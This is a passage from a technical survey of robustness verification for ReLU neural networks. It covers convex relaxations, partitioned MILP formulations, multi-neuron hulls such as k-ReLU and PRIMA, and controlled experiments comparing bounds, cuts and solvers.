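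They then measured how much this limit matters, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. For networks trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, they solved the triangle LPs exactly and estimated the smallest change to an image that could cause an error. The LPs gave only slightly larger guaranteed safe distances than an existing fast method. The smallest harmful changes found by a gradient-based attack were 1.5 to 5 times as large as those distances. A weak attack could explain part of this gap, but the LPs also closed little of the gap to exact MILP results where these were available. This suggests that the triangle itself causes much of the loss.

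Salman and colleagues called this limit the "convex relaxation barrier". It applies only to relaxations that depend on a neuron's input sum alone, and they noted that the work of Anderson and colleagues fell outside their framework. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that a verifier can get past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time, by also using the neuron's individual inputs.

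They built two verifiers. OptC2V starts from the triangle LP and adds the most violated hull inequality for each earlier neuron, in three rounds. FastC2V uses bound propagation:

1. It computes a bound by backward substitution, starting with the same lines as DeepPoly.
2. It passes the input that attains this bound forward through the same lines, which gives a value for every neuron's output.
3. At each neuron, it looks for the hull inequality that these values violate most, and replaces the neuron's upper line with it.
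4. It repeats the backward substitution and keeps the better of the two bounds.

The table shows how many of the first 1,000 images in each test set each method verified, by proving that the classification could not change within a given box. The last column counts the images for which a gradient-based attack found no error, which is an upper limit on the number any method could verify.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | No error found |
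|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 842 |
| Digits, 9 layers of 200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 911 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 831 |
| Photographs, small convolutional | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 482 |

FastC2V proved more images robust than the triangle LP on six of the seven test networks, even though it uses only one upper and one lower line per neuron. The exception was the large convolutional network, which was trained to be easy to verify. Each method also computed its own neuron bounds, so the differences reflect both tighter bounds and a tighter final relaxation. On the fully connected networks, even OptC2V left many images undecided.

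### Exact hulls for both neurons of the example network

For the example network, where y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and o = y1 + y2 − x1, the formula for the hull gives these upper limits:

y1 ≤ 1 + x1 and y1 ≤ 1 + x2

y2 ≤ 1 + x1 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2

Suppose a neuron in the next layer has the input sum y1 + y2 − 2.5. The triangle relaxations allow y1 + y2 to reach 3, so the neuron appears unstable. Summing the hull constraints y1 ≤ 1 + x2 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2, so the neuron is always inactive. Tighter relaxations in one layer can thus remove binary variables from the next.

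For the output o, the hull limits combine to give

o ≤ 2 − max(|x1|, |x2|)

On the edges of the square, this limit is 1, which is the true output, whereas with triangles it was 2 everywhere. At the centre, the hulls still allow o = 2, although the network outputs 0 there. The overall bound is therefore still 2, and the relaxation alone does not prove that o ≤ 1.5.

Each neuron's hull allows an output of 1 at the centre because the centre is the midpoint of two inputs where the neuron outputs 2 and 0. These inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for y1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for y2. No single set of inputs averages to the centre while giving both neurons an average output of 1, because the average of o would then be 2, and o never exceeds 1 at any input. The convex hull of the whole network would therefore give the bound o ≤ 1. The two separate hulls cannot give this bound because neither constrains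 how y1 and y2 vary together.

The hulls do shorten the search. If the solver branches on the first neuron and makes it active, then y1 = x1 + x2 and

o = x2 + y2 ≤ x2 + (1 − x2) = 1

If the solver makes it inactive, then y1 = 0 and

o = y2 − x1 ≤ (1 + x1) − x1 = 1

Both subproblems now satisfy o ≤ 1.5, so the proof takes three LPs instead of the seven needed with the big-M encoding.

In deeper layers, single-neuron hulls lose more information because, like interval arithmetic, they let a neuron's inputs vary independently within a box. Computing the convex hull of the entire network would avoid both problems, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that this is no easier than the original verification problem. Joint relaxations of small groups of neurons are a compromise between single-neuron hulls and the hull of the entire network.

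## Partitioned formulations and relaxations of several neurons at once

The convex hull of a single neuron takes many variables or inequalities to describe because it treats every input separately. It is also a loose relaxation because it ignores the other neurons in the layer. Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues reduce the size of the description by combining a neuron's inputs into a few groups in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (2021). Singh, Ganvir and colleagues tighten the relaxation by relaxing several neurons together in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019).

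### Grouping the inputs of one neuron

Divide the inputs of a neuron into N groups, and let pk be the partial sum of group k, which adds up wi·xi over the inputs in that group. The neuron's input sum is then s = p1 + … + pN + b. Suppose each pk lies between known limits Lk and Uk. The neuron has two cases:

- inactive: y = 0 and p1 + … + pN + b ≤ 0
- active: y = p1 + … + pN + b and y ≥ 0

The ideal encoding in the previous section used Balas's technique to give each case its own copy of every input. Tsay and colleagues copy only the partial sums. Let qk be the copy of pk for the active case, so that pk − qk is the copy for the inactive case. With z = 1 for an active neuron, the constraints are

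y = q1 + … + qN + b·z

y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s

Lk·z ≤ qk ≤ Uk·z for every k

Lk·(1 − z) ≤ pk − qk ≤ Uk·(1 − z) for every k

If z = 0, every qk is 0, so y = 0 and s ≤ 0. If z = 1, every qk equals pk, so y = s ≥ 0. The encoding is therefore exact for any grouping.

With a single group (N = 1), the first constraint gives q1 = y − b·z. Substituting this into q1 ≤ U1·z gives y ≤ (U1 + b)·z, which is y ≤ u·z, and substituting it into p1 − q1 ≥ L1·(1 − z) gives y ≤ s − l·(1 − z). The other two limits follow from y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, so this is the big-M encoding with one redundant variable. With one input per group, qk is wk times the active copy of xk, so this is the encoding with copied inputs, and its relaxation gives the convex hull.

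In an appendix, Tsay and colleagues eliminate the variables qk for any N. This leaves one upper inequality for each set J of groups:

y ≤ (sum of pk − Lk·(1 − z) over k in J) + (b + sum of Uk over k not in J)·z

If Lk and Uk are computed by interval arithmetic, these are the subset inequalities of Anderson and colleagues, restricted to subsets made of whole groups. Splitting a group in two adds inequalities and removes none, and Tsay and colleagues prove that the relaxation becomes strictly tighter. The table gives the size of the encoding for an unstable neuron with 100 inputs.

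| Groups | Variables qk | Linear constraints | Upper inequalities without the qk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 23 | 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 403 | about 10^30 |

For the earlier network with 784 inputs and 200 unstable neurons, big-M needs 984 continuous variables, the formulation with two groups per neuron needs 1,384, and the one with copied inputs needs 89,384. A larger model makes each LP in the search slower. In Tsay and colleagues' experiments, a few groups usually worked better than either big-M or many groups.

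### Which inputs belong together

For a fixed N, the grouping can matter a great deal. Consider the neuron

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 100·x3 + 100·x4 − 101)

with all inputs in [0, 1]. At the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the sum is −1 and the neuron outputs 0, but the big-M relaxation allows y = 50. Grouping x1 with x2 and x3 with x4 barely helps, since the relaxation still allows 49.5. Grouping x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 gives the inequality y ≤ x2 + 100·x4, which forces y to be 0 here. The second grouping succeeds because it puts the two heavily weighted inputs in different groups.

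Tsay and colleagues nevertheless recommend grouping similar weights. They acknowledge that an example with four inputs may suggest the opposite, but a typical neuron has many more influential inputs than groups, so the groups can't isolate them all. If a group mixes large and small weights, its limits restrict only the heavily weighted inputs. For example, x1 + 100·x3 ≤ 90 forces x3 to be at most 0.9 but allows x1 to take any value between 0 and 1 once x3 is at most 0.89, whereas a limit on x1 + x2 restricts both inputs equally.

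They propose two rules for grouping a neuron's inputs by weight. The equal-size rule sorts the weights and cuts the sorted list into N blocks with the same number of inputs, give or take one. With weights −3, −1, 0.5 and 2 and two groups, it puts the negative weights in one group and the positive weights in the other. The equal-range rule makes the blocks span equal ranges of weights. To limit the influence of outliers, it first sets aside the lowest and highest 5% of the weights as the two outer groups, so it needs at least three groups. Both rules did better in their tests than random groups or groups that deliberately mixed large and small weights.

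### Bounds on partial sums

The limits Lk and Uk act as big-M coefficients for the groups, so loose limits weaken the relaxation. The modeller can tighten them by applying the LP version of OBBT to each partial sum. This takes 2N LPs per neuron, or 4N with separate limits for the active and inactive cases. Tsay and colleagues also bounded the total sum, which added two LPs per neuron and improved all their models.

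These LPs can capture dependencies that the hull over a box misses. Suppose y1 and y2 form one group in the input to a second-layer neuron of the example network, each with weight 1. Interval arithmetic bounds y1 + y2 above by 4, because each output can reach 2. An LP over the two triangles gives 3, and a MILP gives the true maximum of 2. The single-neuron hull uses only the separate ranges of y1 and y2, which give the limit of 4. A formulation with a few well-bounded groups can therefore exclude points that this hull allows, even though it has far fewer variables.

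### The joint hull of k neurons

Grouping the inputs still relaxes each neuron separately. The k-ReLU method of Singh and colleagues instead relaxes k unstable neurons in the same layer together. It finds a polyhedron P that contains every combination of the k input sums the network can produce. The signs of the sums divide P into up to 2^k pieces, and on each piece every output is either 0 or equal to its input sum. The relaxation is the convex hull of these pieces in the 2k-dimensional space of sums and outputs.

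The shape of P determines whether this improves on separate triangles. If P is a box, the sums can vary independently, and the joint hull is the combination of the k triangles. Singh and colleagues therefore use DeepPoly's backward substitution to bound every expression that adds or subtracts some of the sums. Each sum has coefficient −1, 0 or 1, and the coefficients can't all be 0, so P has 3^k − 1 constraints. Two neurons give eight constraints, limiting ±s1, ±s2 and ±s1 ± s2. Three neurons give 26, and five give 242.

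Computing exact hulls quickly becomes impractical as k grows. Each added neuron doubles the number of pieces and raises the dimension by two. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, in *PRIMA* (2021), note that the best exact algorithms take time on the order of v^k for v corners in 2k dimensions, and that v can grow exponentially with k. They report that the standard computation takes several minutes for one group of four ReLUs. A layer can also contain many groups, since 100 neurons form 161,700 triples. For groups of five, Singh and colleagues computed the hulls of the ten triples within each group and combined their inequalities, which gives a valid relaxation that is looser than the exact hull.

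Even small groups of neurons can tighten the bounds considerably. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box that bounds the outputs as 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. The box has ten dimensions, so moving from triangles to pairs narrowed the output ranges by a factor of about five on geometric average, and moving to triples narrowed them by a further factor of 1.7.

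### The example network without branching

Singh and colleagues illustrate their method with the same two input sums as the example network, s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2. On the square of allowed inputs, the sums satisfy

|s1| + |s2| ≤ 2

because the left-hand side equals 2·max(|x1|, |x2|). The set P is therefore a diamond with corners (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Separate triangles use only the box around this diamond, which includes impossible combinations such as s1 = s2 = 2.

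For any ReLU, 2y − s = |s|. Substituting this into the equation of the diamond gives

2y1 + 2y2 − s1 − s2 ≤ 2

Since s1 + s2 = 2·x1, this simplifies to

y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1

The output is o = y1 + y2 − x1, so o ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum. One LP now proves that o ≤ 1.5 without branching, whereas big-M needed seven LPs and the single-neuron hulls needed three.

The joint inequality and the bounds y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ s1, y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ s2 together describe the joint hull. The hull has five corners, one for each corner of the diamond and one for its centre, and the real network produces all five. The five inequalities imply the upper-edge constraints of both triangles, so a modeller can drop those constraints.

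A modeller can also add a joint inequality to the big-M encoding as a cut. Venus, a MILP verifier, uses dependencies between neurons too, but its cuts link the neurons' binary variables.

### How PRIMA approximates the hull

PRIMA extends k-ReLU to more groups by computing approximate hulls. It divides a layer into sets, usually of 50 or 100 neurons in the tests on ReLU networks, and then chooses many small groups within each set. The groups may overlap, which lets the verifier capture more dependencies in the layer. For each group, PRIMA uses the same 3^k − 1 constraints on the input sums as Singh and colleagues.

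Instead of taking the hull of all 2^k pieces at once, PRIMA adds one output at a time. The example network shows how this works:

1. Split the diamond into the halves s1 ≤ 0 and s1 ≥ 0, and split each half again by the sign of s2.
2. In the half with s1 ≤ 0, set y2 = 0 on one piece and y2 = s2 on the other. The hull of these two pieces has the upper limit 2y2 − s2 ≤ 2 + s1.
3. In the half with s1 ≥ 0, the same step gives 2y2 − s2 ≤ 2 − s1.
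4. Set y1 = 0 in the first half and y1 = s1 in the second. Both limits now become 2y1 + 2y2 − s1 − s2 ≤ 2, so the hull of the two halves satisfies the joint inequality.

The first hulls are three-dimensional, and only the last one has all four dimensions. This saves time because hulls in fewer dimensions are easier to compute.

PRIMA also computes each hull approximately, using dual polytopes. The corners of a dual polytope correspond to the inequalities of the original, and finding the hull of two polytopes amounts to intersecting their duals. A standard algorithm intersects them by adding the constraints of one dual to the other in sequence, and the number of corners can multiply at every step. PRIMA adds all the constraints at once. It draws a line from each corner that satisfies the new constraints to each corner that violates one, and keeps the first point where the line meets a new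 constraint. It then swaps the duals, repeats this, and combines the points.

This procedure may miss corners of the intersection, which makes the enclosing set in the original space larger but never cuts off a true solution. Müller and colleagues prove that computing each hull takes polynomial time, for given numbers of constraints and corners, and that the result is exact in up to three dimensions. Processing a group of four ReLUs takes less than 50 milliseconds. For groups of three on one digit classifier, PRIMA was on average 200 times faster than the exact computation and only slightly less precise. Müller and colleagues also found that many groups of three worked better than fewer, larger groups. The method also handles max-pooling and curved activation functions such as the sigmoid. *ReLU Hull Approximation* (2024) still treats the balance between speed and precision as an open challenge.

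The table compares how many of the first 1,000 images in each test set each method verified, on four of the networks from the previous section. OptC2V uses the hulls of single neurons.

| Network | Triangle LP | OptC2V | k-ReLU | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 100 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 510 |
| Digits, 9 layers of 200 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 624 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 743 | 771 | 736 | 775 |
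| Photographs, small convolutional | 373 | 398 | 399 | 446 |

The joint inequalities account for only part of these differences. On the fully connected networks, the k-ReLU and PRIMA verifiers also tightened neuron bounds with LPs and used exact MILPs for the second layer. On the convolutional networks, PRIMA encoded some of the last neurons exactly. Differences in neuron bounds may also explain why k-ReLU verified fewer images than the triangle LP on the large convolutional network. Singh and colleagues compared the relaxations more directly by changing nothing else in their verifier. For a small convolutional digit classifier, it verified 20 of 100 images with the triangle relaxation and 35 with joint relaxations.

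### What joint relaxations cannot certify

Joint relaxations don't always improve on the hull of one neuron. The formula max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) contains only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has no other neuron to group with it and reduces to the triangle relaxation. For inputs in [0, 1], this gives an upper bound of 1.5. The neuron's own hull includes the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which gives the exact bound of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev use this example in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024). They count a relaxation as "multi-neuron" if it relates a ReLU's output to any other values in its layer, so their results also cover relaxations that use the hull of a single neuron.

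Their main theorem says that no such relaxation is complete, even if it takes the exact joint hull of every neuron in each layer. A small network shows why. Let x lie in [−1, 1], let y1 = ReLU(x) and y2 = ReLU(−x), and let the next layer compute

g = y1 − ReLU(y1 − y2)

The function g equals min(y1, y2), which is always 0 because one of the first layer's two outputs is 0. The first layer can produce (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its joint hull also contains their average, y1 = y2 = 1/2, where g = 1/2. A separate relaxation of the next layer can't exclude this point because it doesn't account for which pairs the first layer can produce. Multiplying g by 1,000 raises the error to 500, so scaling g can make the error arbitrarily large.

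A joint hull of both layers would give the exact answer here. However, Mao and colleagues insert enough layers that pass the values on unchanged that no relaxation of a fixed number of consecutive layers covers both parts of the network. The same construction makes any relaxation that covers a fixed fraction of the layers inexact, even 99%, so only a hull of the whole network is always exact.

The tightness of the bounds depends on how a network represents a function as well as on the function itself. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network for which the layer-by-layer joint hulls give exact output bounds. Triangles alone lack this property because, according to earlier work they cite, no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs has exact triangle bounds. But the construction by Mao and colleagues adds neurons that clip the output to its true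 range, so building the new network requires the exact bounds that a verifier is trying to compute.

Branching is a practical way to reach completeness. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over branching orders, branch and bound never needs more final subproblems with exact layer hulls than with single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. The proof assumes that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every neuron is stable, but a real verifier can stop once a bound clears the threshold. The result also concerns the number of subproblems rather than running time, and exact layer hulls are intractable to compute for large layers. Joint relaxations that are faster to compute can still serve the same purpose in branch and bound, and Ferrari, Müller and colleagues published a complete verifier of this kind in 2022.

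## Controlled experiments on bounds and formulations

Tighter neuron bounds and stronger constraints both help a solver discard subproblems sooner. But bounds take time to compute, and extra constraints slow down every LP in the search, so only experiments can show whether they save time overall. The most useful experiments change one thing at a time and report build time (computing the bounds and writing the MILP) separately from solve time.

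### Removing one feature at a time

Tjeng and colleagues tested three features of their verifier by removing each in turn:

- Progressive tightening tries interval arithmetic before LPs.
- Local bounds have to hold only for the allowed alterations of one image.
- Separate constants use l and u in the big-M constraints instead of −M and M.

The test network was a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs in two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It was trained for robustness that could be proved with an LP-based bound. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and Gurobi 7.5.2 had at most 1,200 seconds to solve each MILP. The times are averages per image, in seconds.

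| Version | Build time | Solve time | Total | Search nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
| No local bounds | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| No separate constants | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3% |

Progressive tightening affects only the build time. The search averages the same number of nodes without it, because the final encoding is just as strong.

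Without local bounds, the verifier computed one set of bounds for all possible images. This one-off computation took 3,593 seconds (not included in the table), or 0.36 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. Reusing the bounds cuts the remaining build time by more than half, but verification is still slower overall because the solve time rises about 700-fold.

Symmetric constants made the verifier about 1,300 times slower, and 97% of the total was build time. The individual LPs must have become much harder, because their number can't explain the long build. Interval arithmetic bounds the 3,136 neurons of the first layer, so the other neurons and the ten class scores need at most about 3,360 LPs, or at least 1.3 seconds per LP. The version without progressive tightening solved at least half as many LPs in 7.66 seconds, or less than 0.005 seconds each.

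Tjeng and colleagues don't say why. One possible reason is that a neuron with bounds −M and M is always treated as unstable. If the test replaced the bounds of stable neurons too, all 4,804 neurons would have kept their inequalities, compared with an average of 121 unstable neurons in the full method. The test would then have measured the effect of failing to identify stable neurons as well as the effect of larger triangles.

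These ratios come from an easy network, on which the full method settled more than 95% of the images without any branching. On a network with the same architecture but a different kind of robust training, an average of 546 neurons were unstable and the full method took 136 seconds per image. The ablation did not include that network, where the search matters more.

### Linear programs instead of intervals

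*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, by Plate and colleagues, compares interval bounds with LP-based OBBT using a newer solver, Gurobi 11.0.1. The 1,080 networks had one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, and each approximated one of three standard test functions of two variables. The task was to minimise each network's output rather than verify a property, with a limit of 300 seconds.

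The LPs reduced the average width of the neuron bounds to 0.54 times that of the interval bounds and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. Solve time fell to 0.57 times its previous value, but the number of problems solved within the limit rose only from 911 to 912, so the LPs mostly sped up problems that were already solvable.

Two thirds of these networks used a clipped ReLU, which also caps the output at a fixed value. Clipping keeps interval bounds from growing with depth, which leaves less for LPs to improve, so the averages probably understate the benefit of LPs for ordinary ReLU networks.

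### Smaller constants with the same relaxation

Narrower bounds don't always mean a tighter relaxation. Plate and colleagues also tried rescaling each network without changing the function it computes. For any c > 0,

ReLU(c·s) = c·ReLU(s)

so a modeller can multiply a neuron's weights and bias by c and divide the next layer's weights on its output by c. Plate and colleagues chose the factors that minimised the total size of the weights and biases.

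On the 360 ordinary ReLU networks, rescaling narrowed the interval bounds to 0.39 of their original width but reduced solve time only to 0.94 of the original. We would expect little change from the geometry, because rescaling multiplies the triangle by c in both directions and the next layer divides by c, so the relaxation allows the same network outputs as before. In the example network, halving both input sums changes their bounds from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1]. The output becomes o = 2·y1 + 2·y2 − x1, and the relaxation still gives o ≤ 2. Any speedup must come from rounding or from a different path through the search.

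Rescaling followed by LP-based tightening reduced solve time to 0.47 on the 360 ordinary ReLU networks. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.57 for LPs alone, which covers all 1,080 networks. Rescaling can't make a neuron stable, so the extra stable neurons came from the LPs. The combination solved 299 problems, fewer than the 303 solved using the original networks with interval bounds, and Plate and colleagues suggest that a few outliers may account for the average speedup.

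Clipping the outputs at 2 narrowed the bounds to 42% of their original width but reduced solve time only to 93% of its original value. Each clipped neuron needs a second binary variable, which may cancel much of the benefit of the tighter bounds.

### MILP bounds and depth

Badilla and colleagues compared bounds from MILPs and LPs on 96 networks trained to classify digits. They varied the architecture, the kind and strength of regularisation (a training penalty on large weights), and the threshold below which they set weights to zero. The four architectures included one with two layers of 800 neurons and one with ten layers of 100. They gave Gurobi 9.1.2 up to an hour to compute each bound.

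The LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds, but the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. At worst, in a network with ten layers, an LP bound was twice as large as the MILP bound. The LPs had more predictable running times, while the MILPs slowed down sharply on networks with weaker regularisation or less pruning.

Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in verification problems, with ten images for one network of each architecture. Each pixel could change by up to 0.18, and the solver had one hour. They included a third, very crude kind of bound, which gives all the neurons in a layer the same limit and is looser than applying interval arithmetic to each neuron.

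MILP bounds led to the most problems solved to optimality, followed by LP bounds and the crude bounds. The order changed when the count included every problem whose incumbent and bound came within 1% of each other. By that measure, LP bounds did better overall, including on the network with two layers of 800 neurons. MILP bounds were best on the deepest networks, and on shallow ones even the crude bounds worked well.

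Tighter bounds are unlikely to make a problem harder in themselves. Any change in the coefficients can alter a solver's search, and with ten problems per network and no repeated random seeds, a small lead for either method may be chance. The build time strengthens the case for LPs, however. Badilla and colleagues left it out of the verification results, and the MILP bounds still had no clear advantage on shallow networks.

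Zhao and colleagues, using digit classifiers, and Sosnin and Tsay, using controllers over four time steps, earlier obtained results more favourable to MILP bounds. Differences between the networks may explain much of the disagreement. Badilla and colleagues regularised and pruned all their networks. The four-step control problems amount to very deep networks, and Badilla and colleagues also found that LP bounds deteriorate in such networks.

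The two studies also used different amounts of hardware. Badilla and colleagues gave each network four processor cores, while Zhao and colleagues used 512 threads for each layer, so one minute of wall-clock time could use more than eight thread-hours.

Plate and colleagues did not use MILP bounds because they judged that the time spent computing them quickly exceeds the time saved. Whether it does depends on how often the bounds can be reused. Local bounds for an image apply only to questions about that image, but a company that optimises over the same network every day can reuse its bounds each time. The full MILP bounds of Grimstad and Andersson, which took well over an hour per network to compute, would be impractical for one short optimisation but might be acceptable for thousands.

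### Ideal cuts and copied inputs

Anderson and colleagues compared formulations on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs. They chose 100 images at random, each with a random wrong class, and allowed each pixel to change by 0.1. Gurobi 7.5.2 ran on a single thread with a 30-minute limit. In the journal version, they added a second network with the same architecture that used L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

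The table gives average times in seconds, using a shifted geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very long runs.

| Formulation | Standard training | L1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with ideal cuts | 174 | 9.2 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's cuts | 1,233 | 435 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 | 1,646 |
| Copied inputs with Gurobi's cuts | 890 | 1,120 |

Ideal cuts were about 7 times faster than Gurobi's cuts on the first network and 47 times faster on the second. The factor of 7 is an underestimate, because big-M with Gurobi's cuts reached the time limit on 79 of the 100 problems, and the average counts each of those as 1,800 seconds.

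Anderson and colleagues switched off Gurobi's own cuts when they used the ideal ones, so their comparison with the standard solver measures the effect of replacing one set of cuts with another. Comparing the ideal cuts with no cuts at all is a cleaner test, and it showed an even larger improvement. On the first network, the version without cuts finished none of the problems.

The encoding with copied inputs has as tight a relaxation for each neuron as the ideal cuts, but it was 5 times slower than them on the first network and more than 100 times slower on the second. Plate and colleagues say that it brought no significant improvement over big-M in these experiments. That is too negative for the first network, where it reached the time limit on only 19 problems, but on the second network it took more than twice as long as big-M.

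Size is a likely reason, and the problem is clear in a larger network with about 3,600 ReLUs, where each pixel could change by about 0.04. Anderson and colleagues measured the bound before any branching instead of trying to solve these problems completely. Lower values are better, and a negative value proves robustness against the chosen class.

| Formulation | Average bound | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
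| Big-M without cuts | 302 | 3.1 |
| Big-M with ideal cuts | 255 | 8.1 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's cuts, 15-second limit | 290 | 15 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's cuts | 247 | 613 |
| Copied inputs | none | 1,800 |

Gurobi could not solve even the first LP with copied inputs in half an hour. The ideal cuts gave nearly as good a bound as Gurobi's own cuts in about 1/75 of the time. But both bounds were still far above zero, so neither set of cuts came close to a proof at this stage.

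### A few groups of inputs

Partitioned formulations lie between the big-M formulation and the one that copies inputs. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* tests them on three tasks: finding the worst adversarial example, verifying robustness, and finding the adversarial example with the smallest l1 distance. Across these tasks, the partitioned formulations solved 25% more problems than big-M within one hour and were on average 2.2 times faster on the problems solved.

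This speedup is smaller than the factor of 7 for ideal cuts, but the two figures come from different networks and tasks. Groups are easier to use, since the modeller writes all the constraints in advance and needs no callback. The modeller can also combine the two methods, because a formulation with few groups lacks some of the ideal inequalities, and a solver can add them as cuts.

Generating cuts throughout the search can take too long. Tsay and colleagues cite a result by Botoeva and colleagues, who found a good balance when they added cuts at fewer than 0.025% of the nodes. De Palma and colleagues proposed adding cuts only before branching begins.

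Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed earlier that tighter constraints also help verifiers that never branch, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the formulation from that of the neuron bounds.

### Where to spend an extra minute

Bounds and formulations are not independent, because the inequalities of the hull contain the ranges of the neuron's inputs. Take the earlier neuron y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), and suppose that x1 and x2 are the outputs of earlier neurons. Both really lie in [0, 1], but a loose method gives [0, 2]. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the correct output is 0. The relaxations allow these values of y:

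| Ranges of x1 and x2 | Triangle | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| [0, 1] | 0.25 | 0 |

At this point, correcting the ranges improves the triangle relaxation by exactly the same amount as replacing it with the hull, and only the two changes together give the correct output. Better ranges can also prove a neuron inactive, which removes its binary variable. With a bias of −2.5, the ranges [0, 1] would do this, but with [0, 2] the neuron would still look unstable, whichever constraints the modeller used.

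Tsay and colleagues plotted a similar comparison for a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They drew its relaxation with 1, 2, 5 and 20 groups per neuron, first with interval bounds and then with LP bounds. The LP bounds made the relaxation much tighter, and a few groups per neuron were enough to approximate each neuron's convex hull closely.

Once the bounds are exact, tightening the constraints helps more than further work on the bounds. In the two-neuron example network, the bounds of [−2, 2] on both input sums are exact, but using the hull reduces the number of LPs needed for the proof from seven to three.

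For networks of the size in these experiments, a minute is often enough for both improvements. Tjeng and colleagues computed all the local bounds for an image in 3.44 seconds, and the ideal cuts of Anderson and colleagues added about five seconds before branching. It therefore makes sense to start with interval bounds, then compute local LP bounds, and then add ideal cuts or a few groups. MILP bounds come later, for deep networks or when the modeller can reuse the bounds many times. This order is inferred from separate experiments on different networks, so it may not be best for every problem. In practice, global solvers combine several bound-tightening methods with additional heuristics, according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*.

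### Changing the network

If the modeller can choose how to train the network, changing the training may speed up solving more than any change to the encoding. Plate and colleagues compared networks trained with and without L1 regularisation, using 360 runs at each penalty level. The solver finished 151 runs without regularisation, 287 with the weakest penalty and 358 with a stronger one. The weakest penalty cut solve time to 28% of its unregularised value, and the stronger one cut it to 6%. Moderate penalties sometimes made the networks more accurate on new data, but the strongest made them less accurate.

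Dropout had the opposite effect. At a rate of 10%, it made the resulting problems almost six times slower to solve. Networks trained with dropout had about four times as many linear regions and fewer stable neurons.

In experiments by Anderson and colleagues, L1 regularisation raised the share of stable neurons from 28% to 73%. With ideal cuts, the average solve time fell from 174 to 9 seconds, although the regularised network also trained for more epochs and at a different learning rate. Its accuracy was 98.0%, compared with 97.2% without regularisation.

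Pruning a trained network can make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues took a classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, set the smallest 80% of the weights in that layer and the smallest quarter in the output layer to zero, and rescaled the rest. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that timed out fell from 16% to 3%, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. A proof for the pruned network does not apply to the original, so the user would have to deploy the pruned one.

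### Solvers and chance

The choice of solver also affects running time. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with two open-source solvers, the average time on the network from their ablation rose from 3.5 seconds to 19 seconds with Cbc and 36 seconds with GLPK. GLPK reached the time limit on almost 4% of the images, while Gurobi finished them all.

The ablation and the tests of ideal cuts both used Gurobi 7.5.2, which is several major versions old. A newer version may find better cuts or tighten more bounds on its own, so the ratios could differ as well as the absolute times. The 2025 experiments with Gurobi 11.0.1 confirm that LP bounds still help, but they don't test ideal cuts or verification.

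All the networks were small by modern standards. The largest in the ablation and the formulation tests had a few thousand ReLUs. Badilla and colleagues used at most 1,600 in the architectures named above, and Plate and colleagues used at most 500. Many experiments also used only one trained network for each architecture and training method. Anderson and colleagues warn that difficulty can vary dramatically between networks that differ only in their weights, so testing 100 images on one network doesn't show how another network with the same architecture would behave.

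## MILP verifiers tested on whole networks, from Sherlock to Venus

Tjeng and colleagues also ran their verifier, MIPVerify, on much larger networks than the one in their ablation. It settled all but 0.31% of the images on a network with 107,496 ReLUs, but ran out of time on 16% of the images on a network with only 500. Other MILP verifiers from 2017 to 2020 had similarly uneven results. Specialised verifiers have since overtaken all these tools, but the trials still show what makes a network hard to verify exactly.

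### A yes-or-no question for the solver

Lomuscio and Maganti built the simplest pipeline, which later grew into a toolkit called NSVerify. The user supplies a network and linear constraints that describe the allowed inputs and the unwanted outputs. The program writes the big-M encoding, with its single large constant, and uses Gurobi to search for an allowed input that produces an unwanted output.

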